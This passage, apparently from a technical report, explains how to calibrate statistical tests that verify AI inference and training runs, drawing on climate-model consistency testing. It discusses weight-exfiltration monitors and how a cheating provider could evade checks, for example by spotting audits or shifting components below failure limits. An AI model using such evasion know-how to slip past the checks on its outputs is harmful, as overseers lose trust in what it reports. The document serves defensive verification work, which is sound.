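A better detection rate hardly helps, since catching all 100 cheats would raise the share of correct accusations only to 9.1%. Reducing the false accusation rate to 0.01% would raise it to 91%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about software that looks for hackers on computer networks, and concluded that the false alarm rate limits such systems.

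The calculation needs the share of provers who cheat, which may be unknown. In an agreement between two states, there is no population of similar provers to count, and the two sides will probably disagree about how likely cheating was to begin with. The verifier can still report the likelihood ratio, which is 99 in this example. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 999 that the prover cheated would then put the chance of cheating at 9%, and someone who started with odds of 1 to 9 would put it at 92%.

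### How many honest runs a calibration needs

To claim a false accusation rate of 0.01%, the verifier has to show that honest runs almost never fail. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent honest runs is (1 - *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 - 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

TAO raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs. By the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, that result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%, so it can't establish a lower rate. To support a rate of 0.01%, the verifier would need about 30,000 honest runs without a false alarm.

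Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it also applies to subgroups of patients, such as one age group. Runs on one type of chip are a subgroup too, so if only 40 of the 1,000 honest runs used an H100, the rate for H100s could be as high as 7%. The calibration gives no limit for a chip that nobody tested.

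A verifier can also set the threshold from the ranks of its calibration scores, a method known as conformal testing. It gives each new score *S* a p-value, which for any test is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true:

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as *S*)/(*n* + 1).

A verifier that rejects runs when *p* is at most 1% will falsely accuse at most 1% of honest runs from the same population, whatever the shape of the distribution. This follows from the ranking argument used earlier for new configurations. With 99 calibration runs, the verifier would reject only scores above all 99. The smallest possible p-value with *n* calibration runs is 1/(*n* + 1), so a threshold of one in a million requires at least 999,999 honest runs.

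The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the verifier might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) examines how far the rate for a single set can differ from that average. With 99 runs, the true false accusation rate has a 13% chance of exceeding 2% and a 5% chance of exceeding 3%. With 999 runs and a threshold at the tenth-largest score, the chance of a rate above 2% falls to about 0.5%. A verifier that plans to keep one calibration set for years should collect enough runs to make a rate well above 1% unlikely.

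### Extrapolating beyond the data

Few verifiers can afford a million honest runs, so some fit a curve to the largest honest scores and extend it. The usual choice is the generalised Pareto distribution. For scores above a starting point *t*, it gives

P(*S* > *t* + *y* | *S* > *t*) = (1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(-1/*ξ*),

where *σ* sets the scale and *ξ* the shape. A negative *ξ* means that scores have an upper limit.

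*Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) applies this method to a checksum test for BF16 matrix products. The test checks the total of each row, like the checksum test described earlier, and each product has 4,096 rows. Khosla ran 20,000 honest products on a Tesla T4, an older NVIDIA chip, which gave about 80 million row scores. Khosla aimed for one false alarm per million products, or about 2.4 per ten billion rows, a rate far too low to observe directly.

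Fitting the curve to scores above the 99th percentile gave a threshold of 3.14 millionths. Fitting it to scores above the 99.9th percentile gave 3.34 millionths, 6% higher. The implied upper limits on honest scores differed more, at 3.74 and 4.60 millionths.

Agreement between the two fits doesn't show that either is right. The largest score in an earlier pilot of 2,000 honest products on the same set-up was 3.25 millionths, which is above the threshold Khosla adopted. If the false alarm rate were one in a million, the chance of seeing a score above the threshold in 2,000 products would be 0.2%. The pilot therefore suggests that the true rate is higher, although Khosla finds it reassuring that the threshold lies between the largest scores of two samples.

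Even this threshold caught only 76% of single-bit errors in the exponent and none of 600 samples with errors in the lowest three fraction bits. Khosla warns against using it on other hardware.

### Why tokens don't count as separate trials

The rule of three assumes independent trials. A 500-token reply does not count as 500 independent trials, because its tokens share a prompt, a chip and stored attention data. If rounding makes one token unstable, it may well make the next one unstable too.

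In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) re-ran honest replies with a shared seed and counted the tokens that didn't match. Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 4.61 mismatches per reply, but the mismatches were clustered. If they had fallen independently across replies of equal length, about 1% of replies would have had none, but 25% had none. Differences in length explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

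A standard correction estimates how much dependent data is worth. If each reply has *m* tokens and any two scores within a reply have correlation *ρ*, then *N* tokens carry about as much information about the average score as

*N*/(1 + (*m* - 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 500 tokens per reply and a correlation of only 0.01, half a million tokens are worth about 83,000.

Karvonen and colleagues built their test batches by drawing tokens at random from each configuration, which breaks up clusters of discrepancies within a reply. An auditor who checks one reply sees all its tokens together, so scores for real replies probably vary more than scores for the shuffled batches. A threshold set to give 1% false accusations on shuffled batches could therefore give more than 1% on real replies. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues avoid this problem by counting each whole reply as one trial.

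Values within a tensor can also depend on each other, but the verifier can test for this. If Khosla's rows were independent, the number of rows scoring above the 99th percentile would vary between products as a binomial distribution predicts. The measured variance was 98.5% of the prediction, so the rows were close to independent at that threshold. They could still be related at much higher scores. The test matrices also held random numbers, whereas real activations often share a few very large entries.

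### Thousands of operators and provers

Even a low false alarm rate per test makes a false alarm likely over many tests. If a verifier checks 4,096 operators and each independent test has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, an honest run has a 98% chance of failing at least one. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, used earlier for a tensor of a million elements, which divides the permitted overall rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each operator's rate must be about 0.00024%. By the rule of three, supporting that rate for each operator requires 1.2 million honest runs without an alarm.

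A verifier can avoid most of this by giving each run a single score, such as the largest ratio of discrepancy to tolerance at any operator, and calibrating that score on whole honest runs. The maximum already accounts for the number of operators and any dependence between them, so 300 honest runs without an alarm would support a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The same problem arises across training steps and provers. An agency that tests 1,000 honest provers at a 1% false-positive rate will falsely accuse about ten of them. It can apply the Bonferroni correction to limit the chance of even one false accusation, or it can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of its accusations that are false. To keep this rate at or below *q*, the usual method sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most *kq*/*m*, and flags the first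 *k*. For 1,000 provers and *q* = 10%, it could flag 20 provers if each had a p-value of at most 0.002.

A false discovery rate of 10% is reasonable for choosing whom to investigate, but it would be a poor standard for penalties because about one in ten of the penalised provers may be honest.

When provers share one calibration set, their p-values depend on each other, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If the calibration runs happened to have unusually little numerical noise, every honest prover looks more suspicious at once. Several simultaneous alarms are therefore weaker evidence of tampering than they would be if the p-values were independent.

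### Continuous monitoring

An inference provider may face checks every day. If each day's check has a 1% false accusation rate and the results are independent, an honest provider has a 97% chance of failing at least once in a year. A sequential test instead combines the evidence from successive checks and limits the chance of a false accusation over the whole period.

The statistician Abraham Wald designed the best-known version, the sequential probability ratio test. The verifier multiplies the likelihood ratios of successive observations. It accuses the prover if the product reaches about (1 - *β*)/*α*, clears the prover if the product falls to about *β*/(1 - *α*), and otherwise makes another observation. *α* is the permitted rate of false accusation and *β* is the permitted rate of missed fraud. For *α* = 1% and *β* = 5%, the limits are about 95 and 0.05.

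A provider that stays in business can cheat after the verifier has cleared it, so the verifier needs a test it can keep running indefinitely, which e-values make possible. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Likelihood ratios are one example. Brannath and Fischer explain that the verifier can keep multiplying e-values for as long as it likes, provided each has an average of at most 1 given the earlier results. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the product ever reaches 1/*α* is then at most *α*. Similarly, a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100.

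Suppose a certain kind of mismatch appears in 5% of honest replies and 20% of dishonest ones. Each reply with the mismatch multiplies the evidence by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each reply without it by 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84. For an honest prover, the average factor is exactly 1. For a dishonest one, the evidence reaches 100 after about 33 replies on average.

The guarantee fails if a permitted configuration is noisier than the verifier assumed. On a chip where the mismatch appears in 15% of honest replies, the product tends to grow and reaches 100 after about 75 replies. Longer monitoring makes a false accusation practically certain. The honest rate in the formula therefore has to be an upper limit on the mismatch rate of the noisiest permitted configuration.

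Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built a monitor of this kind. For each reply, they record whether any token failed to match where the verifier's top two candidates were separated by at least a certain gap. They use seven gaps, which gives seven yes-or-no events per reply. They chose the gaps using 125 honest replies, then used another 125 to set an upper limit *q* on how often each event occurs. The limits are deliberately cautious, so even an event that never occurred in the second set gets a limit of 5.6%.

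After each reply, the evidence for an event changes by the factor

1 + *λ*(*A* - *q*),

where *A* is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The program chooses *λ* using only earlier replies, and sets it to zero unless the event has been occurring more often than *q*. At the largest permitted *λ*, an event with a limit of 5.6% multiplies the evidence by 9.4, and a reply without the event halves it. The monitor averages the evidence for the seven events and raises an alarm at 200. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, including a 0.5% allowance for a misleading calibration.

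In tests on four models, none of the honest sequences raised an alarm within 250 replies. A simpler rule, which raised an alarm at the first token that looked bad enough, flagged at least 98% of them. The honest sequences all came from reshuffling one pool of 250 replies per model, so they are not independent confirmations. The guarantee also holds only if the prompts, model, chip and software stay the same as in the calibration. On the two mixture-of-experts models, honest mismatches were so common that the monitor usually missed the subtler deviations.

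E-values also let an auditor use earlier results to choose the next request. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops tests for this kind of auditing. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (2025) applies e-values to many hypotheses at once.

Even strong sequential evidence has to be weighed against the base rate of cheating. If the likelihood ratio is 200 in favor of cheating and 1 prover in 1,000 cheats, the chance that this prover cheated is only about 17%.

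### How many requests to audit

A weak test can catch a persistent cheat if the verifier repeats it often enough. Guo and colleagues consider a provider that cheats on 10% of requests and a test that detects 1% of those. Each audit then has a 0.1% chance of catching the provider. For a 95% chance of catching it at least once, the auditor needs

*N* = ln 0.05/ln(1 - 0.1 × 0.01), or about 3,000 audits.

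The number of audits needed depends on how often the provider cheats, not on how many requests it serves, so auditing a very large service can take relatively little work. For a provider that cheats on 1% of requests, the auditor needs about 30,000 audits. The provider must also be unable to tell audits from ordinary requests, or it will answer the audits honestly.

The calculation assumes that the test never flags an honest reply. Even a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would give an honest provider a 26% chance of at least one alarm in 3,000 audits. The auditor could require several alarms before accusing anyone. With 8,000 audits and a minimum of four alarms, an honest provider has about a 0.9% chance of being accused, and the cheat has a 97% chance. Allowing for false alarms at this rate takes more than twice as many audits. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, an honest provider would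 produce about as many alarms as the original calculation expects from the cheat.

### A p-value of 0.95

*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a test that reverses the usual meaning of a p-value. The company inference.net uses it to check a network of independently owned GPUs. For every token, the provider returns the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. The verifier recomputes them at ten random positions by default, keeps the candidates that appear on both lists, and pools the provider's values into one sample and its own into another.

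It then runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. For each value *x*, the test compares the share of each sample that is at most *x*. The statistic *D* is the largest difference between those shares. inference.net accepts a provider only if the p-value is at least 0.95, whereas an ordinary test would reject one if the p-value fell below 0.05.

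If the samples were independent and the provider honest, the p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the rule would reject about 95% of honest providers. But in Singh's experiments, honest runs on an H100 and an RTX 4090 gave p-values above 0.999. An FP8 version of the model gave about 0.150 and a smaller model about 0.006. With the usual threshold of 0.05, the FP8 version would have passed.

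The rule works because the samples are paired. Both sides calculate log-probabilities for the same tokens in the same positions, so each of an honest provider's values almost equals the verifier's. With 100 values on each side, two independent samples typically have a *D* of about 0.12. Honest paired samples can be much closer, and a *D* of up to 0.07 passes the rule. Because paired samples aren't independent, the p-value is useful here only as a distance score, and 0.95 is a tolerance that needs calibration on honest runs like any other.

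The score also changes with the amount of data. A *D* of 0.05 gives a p-value above 0.999 with 100 values per side, but about 0.16 with 1,000. Singh suggests sampling more positions when a provider's result is borderline. If an honest provider's chip causes a small but steady difference, the extra sampling could turn a pass into a failure. The verifier would need a separate limit for each sample size, or a fixed limit on *D*.

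Pooling the values also discards how they are paired. If a provider swapped the log-probabilities of two positions, both samples would contain the same numbers and *D* would be zero. Singh also tracks the correlation between paired values, which would reveal the swap. Comparing the values pair by pair would be a more direct test.

### From a flag to an accusation

A score beyond the tolerance should raise a flag, but the flag means only that the result was unusual for the configurations in the calibration set. For instance, an old conversation template probably explains much of two high scores in Karvonen and colleagues' audit of public providers. The right response to a flag is to investigate further, perhaps by sampling more of the prover's work. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies for how long to wait before acting on network alarms, because acting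 on every alarm is costly when few users are hackers.

The verifier next re-runs the flagged job with the same chip, kernels, parallel layout and batch size that the prover declared. It should also test fresh jobs, because repeating the same calculation on the same machine usually gives the same numbers, which adds no new evidence. The pattern of results across these jobs narrows down the cause.

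| Result of the repeat tests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The discrepancy disappears on the declared configuration | Honest noise that the calibration missed |
| Two of the verifier's own matched machines disagree | A fault on the verifier's side |
| One of the prover's chips differs from others of the same model | A faulty chip |
| All of the prover's machines show the same discrepancy | Wrong settings, a bug or a deliberate substitution |
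| Ordinary jobs fail, but jobs the prover knows are tests pass | Selective cheating or an intermittent fault |

Faulty chips are common enough to take seriously. Khosla cites reports from Google and Meta of processors that returned wrong answers without warning, and Google traced its cases to manufacturing defects. A checksum test may miss a faulty chip. In work by Ma and colleagues that Khosla describes, one such test failed to flag the errors on 14 of 15 machines known to be unhealthy. Re-running the same job on another chip of the same model is a more direct check.

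If the discrepancy persists on matched hardware and across several of the prover's chips, the verifier has good evidence that the prover broke the specification, but still doesn't know why. For example, according to Karvonen and colleagues, a sampling bug at Anthropic sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. A re-run would have exposed a real departure from the specification, but the bug harmed the company's own service.

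An accusation of cheating needs evidence of intent, which a tolerance can't supply. Testing a specific suspicion can help. If the provider's numbers don't match the promised model but do match a 4-bit version on the same chip, the likelihood ratio in favour of substitution can be enormous. The provider could still have loaded the wrong file by mistake, but that explanation would be less believable if there were false records, large savings or a pattern of substitution only on requests that look unaudited.

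The verifier should also let the prover respond before making the accusation public, and should share the inputs and code so that a third party can repeat the tests. Smaller measures can come sooner. For example, a customer could withhold payment for a job that fails on matched hardware since, whatever the reason, the provider didn't deliver what it promised.

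## How climate scientists test a model on a new computer

Climate scientists were separating harmless rounding from real errors long before anyone needed to verify AI computations. A climate model simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice in short time steps, each starting from the results of the one before. Moving the model to a new machine or changing the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) changes the rounding. Weather is chaotic, so a difference in the last digit grows until the two runs have different storms on different days. This doesn't matter if the simulated climate, the long-run statistics of that weather, stays the same. But programming errors and faulty compilers also change the results, so scientists have to determine whether a difference comes from one of these or only from rounding.

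### Comparing how fast differences grow

In 1997 J. M. Rosinski and D. L. Williamson published a test for the Community Climate Model, an American model of the atmosphere. They ran the model twice on a trusted machine, changing the starting temperatures in the second run by about the size of a rounding error. The gap between the two runs showed how quickly harmless differences grow. They then ran the model on the new machine and measured how quickly it diverged from the first trusted run. They measured each gap as the root mean square difference in temperature over two simulated days (Milroy, 2018, *Climate Model Quality Assurance through Consistency Testing and Error Source Identification*).

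The rule, as stated in UCAR's *How do I verify that my port of the CCM*, is that the new machine should diverge no faster than the slightly altered run on the trusted one. (UCAR is the consortium that manages the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, or NCAR.)

A developers' guide from UCAR describes three faulty ports that went through this test. In one, someone had accidentally changed the greenhouse gas concentration, and in another, a diffusion coefficient was 15% too high. Both diverged too fast and failed. The third, in which the developers had deliberately lowered an ocean mixing coefficient, passed. The ocean and atmosphere exchanged data only once per simulated day. By the time the change reached the atmosphere, the error in the ocean was already at the level where rounding differences stop growing, so it looked like rounding.

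The test stopped working when NCAR introduced CAM5, a new version of its atmosphere model. Some of CAM5's formulas turn tiny differences in input into large differences in output, so honest runs exceed the limits within a few time steps. *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (Baker, Hammerling and colleagues, 2015) describes how NCAR was checking ports by then. Someone ran the model on the new machine for several hundred simulated years, typically 400, and a senior climate scientist decided whether the output looked right.

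### The ensemble consistency test

Baker and colleagues wanted a cheaper and more objective test for the Community Earth System Model (CESM), which had about 1.5 million lines of code. Their test compares new runs with an ensemble, a set of trusted runs that differ only in tiny changes to their starting conditions. The spread of the ensemble shows how much the output varies for harmless reasons. The test has six steps:

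1. Run 151 one-year simulations on a trusted machine, each with a different random change of about 10^-14 to the starting temperatures.
2. Average each of 120 output variables, such as rainfall, over the year and the globe.
3. Standardise each average by subtracting the ensemble mean and dividing by the standard deviation, since the variables have different units.
4. Convert the 120 averages into principal components. These are weighted sums of the variables that are uncorrelated with each other across the ensemble. Keep the 50 that explain the most variation.
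5. Run the new configuration three times with random starting changes and calculate the same 50 scores for each run.
6. Count a component as failed if its score is more than two standard deviations from the ensemble mean in at least two of the three runs. Reject the configuration if three or more components fail.

The test uses principal components because many of the variables move together. Among the 120 global averages, 52 were highly correlated. A count of failed variables would therefore depend on whether an error affected a large group of related variables or one isolated variable. Components can also reveal odd combinations, such as a run with both heavy rainfall and clear skies, even when each is within its normal range.

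Uncorrelated components also make it possible to calculate the false alarm rate, the climate scientists' equivalent of the false accusation rate. Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *The ensemble consistency test*, give the formula. If a score follows a normal distribution, it falls more than two standard deviations from the mean with probability *r* = 0.0455. The chance that this happens in at least two of three runs is

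*p* = 3*r*²(1 - *r*) + *r*³ = 0.006.

With *N* independent components, the chance that at least three fail is

1 - Σ C(*N*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 - *p*)^(*N* - *k*), summed over *k* = 0, 1 and 2,

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* components from *N*. For 50 components this gives 0.35%. Baker and colleagues had chosen their settings by simulation to get a rate of 0.5%.

They then tried the test on changes whose effects they thought they knew, and on some they were unsure about.

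| Change | Expected result | Components that failed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five changes of compiler, optimisation or threading | pass | 0 to 2 | all passed |
| Eleven altered physical parameters | fail | 1 to 45 | ten failed, one passed |
| Nine runs on other machines | probably pass | 0 to 5 | six passed, three failed |
| Aggressive optimisation with three compiler versions | unknown | 1, 1 and 38 | two passed, one failed |

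The altered parameter that passed the test controls horizontal diffusion. It affects small-scale extremes such as heavy rain but hardly changes a global annual average. The compiler version with 38 failed components probably had a fault, and the team decided it was easier to stop using that version than to find the cause.

The method also caught errors that nobody had planted. An early version flagged the model on a supercomputer called Mira, and investigators found a bug in the code that generates random clouds. The bug appeared only on machines that store the bytes of a number in the opposite order from most others. Later, new sea-ice code failed on every machine, although its developers had believed it would not change the simulated climate. In three tests on NCAR's own computer, 19 or 20 components failed with the new code, versus at most one with the old. Developers found several errors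 in the new code, along with settings that needed adjusting.

### Ensembles that were too narrow

The three machines that failed did so narrowly, with four or five failed components. Baker and colleagues tested two of them, Mira and Blue Waters, eight times each against four ensembles built with different compilers or optimisation settings. With each ensemble, some tests passed and some failed. Either the machines had subtle faults or the ensembles didn't include all the honest variation.

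The runs in the original ensemble all used one compiler on one machine and differed only in their starting temperatures. Milroy, Baker and colleagues (2016) found in *Towards characterizing the variability of statistically consistent Community Earth System Model simulations* that the test became more accurate when the ensemble contained equal numbers of runs from three compilers. They recommended ensembles of 300 or 453 runs.

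They also traced Mira's failures to a processor instruction called fused multiply-add, which calculates *a* × *b* + *c* with one rounding instead of two. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 1.23 - 1.51. With separate instructions, it rounds the product 1.5129 to 1.51 and gets 0. With the fused instruction, it gets the correct answer, 0.0029. When the researchers turned the instruction off, Mira passed.

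Price-Broncucia and colleagues saw the same effect years later in a different atmosphere model, MPAS-A. On a new NCAR machine, 88% of tests failed with fused multiply-add on and 0.1% failed with it off. Turning it on changed the output about as much as changing a physical parameter by 1% to 10%, and nobody yet knows exactly why.

Scientists widened the ensemble to include other compilers, but they got Mira to pass by turning off fused multiply-add, even though that instruction should, if anything, make the results more accurate. They had to choose between these repairs themselves, because a failed test shows only that two configurations differ. A verifier faces the same choice when an honest chip or kernel falls outside its calibration set.

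### Testing after nine time steps

Two years after the compiler study, *Nine time steps*, by Milroy, Baker and colleagues, showed that an ensemble test worked at the ninth time step. Nine steps cover about four and a half simulated hours and take roughly a seventieth of the computing time of a one-year run. Many scientists had assumed that a few steps would be too short for the test, because differences grow quickly and unevenly at the start. By the ninth step, nearly all the variables had diverged between runs, but most were still within a narrow range.

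To choose the ensemble size, climate scientists ran 801 simulations that differed only in their starting temperatures. They repeatedly built an ensemble from some of the runs and tested others against it. Those runs should all pass, so any failure was a false alarm. With 350 runs in the ensemble, the median false alarm rate fell below 0.5%, and the rate varied little between ensembles.

For each change they wanted to test, the researchers made 30 runs and applied the pass rule to all 4,060 possible groups of three, which gave a failure rate instead of a single pass or fail. The nine-step test and the one-year test usually agreed, but the cases where they disagreed show what each can miss.

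| Change | Nine-step test | One-year test |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal diffusion | clear failure | 33% of groups failed |
| Bare glacier ice reflects no light | 96.3% of groups failed | 12.8% of groups failed |
| Different random number generator | failed | passed |
| Land north of 57°N reflects no light | passed | some groups failed |
| Much faster drainage from deep soil | passed | some groups failed |

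The glacier change affected only 0.36% of the model's grid cells. The early test detected it because the climate had not yet had time to react. Over a year, feedbacks spread the effect unevenly around the globe and averaging hid most of it. The early test was too sensitive to a change in the random number generator, which affects the first few hours of a run but not the climate.

Milroy and colleagues designed the last two changes in the table to pass the nine-step test. The simulation starts on 1 January, when the far north gets almost no sunlight, so the reflectivity of the ground there makes no difference in the first few hours. The drainage change begins deep in the soil and takes months to affect the air. The researchers had asked climate scientists and software engineers for changes that would pass the nine-step test but fail the one-year test. Such changes were very hard to find, so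 the researchers recommend running the nine-step test first, and the one-year test only if the nine-step test fails.

### Choosing the settings for another model

The original settings suited the 2015 version of CESM. By version 2.3, its atmosphere model had 275 usable output variables, up from 108 in the nine-step study. Price-Broncucia and colleagues worked out a procedure for choosing new settings.

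Climate scientists first make a large trial set of runs, about ten times as many as there are variables. The starting change affects only temperature, so they let the runs continue until it has spread to the other variables. They judge this by counting the variables that still fail a normality test and waiting for the count to level off. They then keep enough components to explain 95% of the variation and increase the ensemble size until the number of components stops changing. Finally, they set the cutoff for each score and measure the false alarm rate on trusted runs that weren't part of the ensemble.

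| | Original CESM test | MPAS-A | CESM 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated time | one year | 12 steps | 7 steps |
| Variables | 120 | 43 | 275 |
| Components | 50 | 26 | 130 |
| Cutoff, in standard deviations | 2 | 2 | 2.24 |
| Runs in the ensemble | 151 | 200 | 1,800 |

If CESM 2.3 had kept the old cutoff of 2 with 130 components, the formula above would give a false alarm rate of 4.4%, about nine times the target. Raising the cutoff to 2.24 reduces the predicted rate to 0.2%. The measured rate was about 0.5%, partly because the scores aren't exactly normal.

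The ensemble has to be large because a small one distorts the components. It overestimates the variance of the largest components, so the test misses real errors there, and underestimates the variance of the smallest, which causes false alarms. These effects don't cancel out, and no simple correction works, because the distortion varies unpredictably from one ensemble to the next.

Price-Broncucia and colleagues also measured how small an error the test could detect. They changed four parameters of MPAS-A by 0.1% to 100%. The model failed every test when a parameter was off by 10%. For most parameters, the test began to detect changes between 1% and 10%, but for one it detected a change of 0.1%.

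In another experiment, they rewrote a short piece of code in two ways, one correct and one with a counting error. After six simulated hours, the root mean square difference in horizontal wind from the original code was 0.12430 for the correct version and 0.12436 for the faulty one, so a simple tolerance on that difference could hardly separate them. The ensemble test rejected the correct version 0.22% of the time and the faulty one every time.

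The scientists couldn't test a switch from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic. A change of 10^-14 in the starting temperatures disappears when the computer stores them in 32 bits, so all the test runs would have been identical. How to compare a low-precision run with a high-precision ensemble is still an open question.

### Testing each variable separately

Kelleher and Mahajan (2026), in *Enhanced climate reproducibility testing with false discovery rate correction*, describe a test for the US Department of Energy's climate model, E3SM, and propose a replacement. Each night, the system runs the latest code 30 times and compares the results with 30 runs of an approved version. For each of 120 variables, it calculates the annual global average and applies a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 5% level, without using principal components.

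About six of the 120 variables should fail by chance, but related variables tend to fail together, so the count varies a lot. To find a limit, the developers drew two groups of 30 from a pool of 150 trusted runs and counted the failures, then repeated this 500 times. They set the limit at 13 failed variables, which should have given a false alarm rate of 5%, but the rate in operation has been about 7.5%. The count doesn't measure how strongly each variable fails, so a change that drastically altered ten variables could pass.

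Kelleher and Mahajan instead apply the false discovery rate correction described in the previous section and reject the new code if any variable still differs significantly. This limit comes from theory, so the developers don't need a new pool of trusted runs whenever the model changes substantially. In trials, the new test raised fewer false alarms and generally detected small parameter changes better.

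The E3SM approach needs 30 new runs for every check, while the CESM test needs three. CESM's developers do most of the computing once, when they build the ensemble. This approach would probably suit a verifier that checks many provers against the same specification, provided the specification doesn't change often.

E3SM also has a much shorter test, which runs the model with time steps of one and two seconds. Correct solutions should get closer together as the steps get shorter, and the test checks whether the new code follows the same pattern as the old.

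### Applying the lessons to AI

The strongest lesson for AI verification is to vary the software as well as the inputs. Changing only the starting temperatures gave an ensemble too narrow to cover the variation between honest machines, which supports the earlier advice to calibrate across chips and kernels as well as prompts. Perturbing the inputs would also work badly in BF16, where neighbouring numbers are too far apart to represent such tiny changes.

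The success of the nine-step test also supports checking training in short segments, though the verifier still has to sample those segments from the whole run.

Climate scientists chose a false alarm rate before they tested new machines, and Price-Broncucia and colleagues recalculated the cutoff when the number of variables grew. They introduced deliberate errors of different sizes to measure how well the test detected them. An AI verifier could similarly alter the weights by 0.1%, 1% and 10% and report the detection rate for each.

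An AI verifier that re-runs single operators on recorded inputs can compare the results number by number. Global averages discard most of that detail. Price-Broncucia and colleagues note that averaging over space in an ocean model erased the effects of the changes scientists wanted to detect.

The climate tests also assume that nobody is trying to cheat. The original CESM test rejects a result only if at least three of 50 components exceed their limits, so a cheat could move two of them by any amount. By the formula above, the altered result would still pass about 75% of the time, failing only when another component exceeded its limit by chance. A result with all 50 components shifted by half a standard deviation would pass about 96% of the time. The test doesn't check the other 70 components.

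Changes that escape the nine-step test were hard to find, but this is reassuring only if errors are accidental. Milroy and colleagues constructed two such changes using their knowledge of what the test measures and when. A verifier that borrows the method should therefore randomly choose which steps and which combinations of outputs to compare, and reveal the choice only after the prover has committed to its results.
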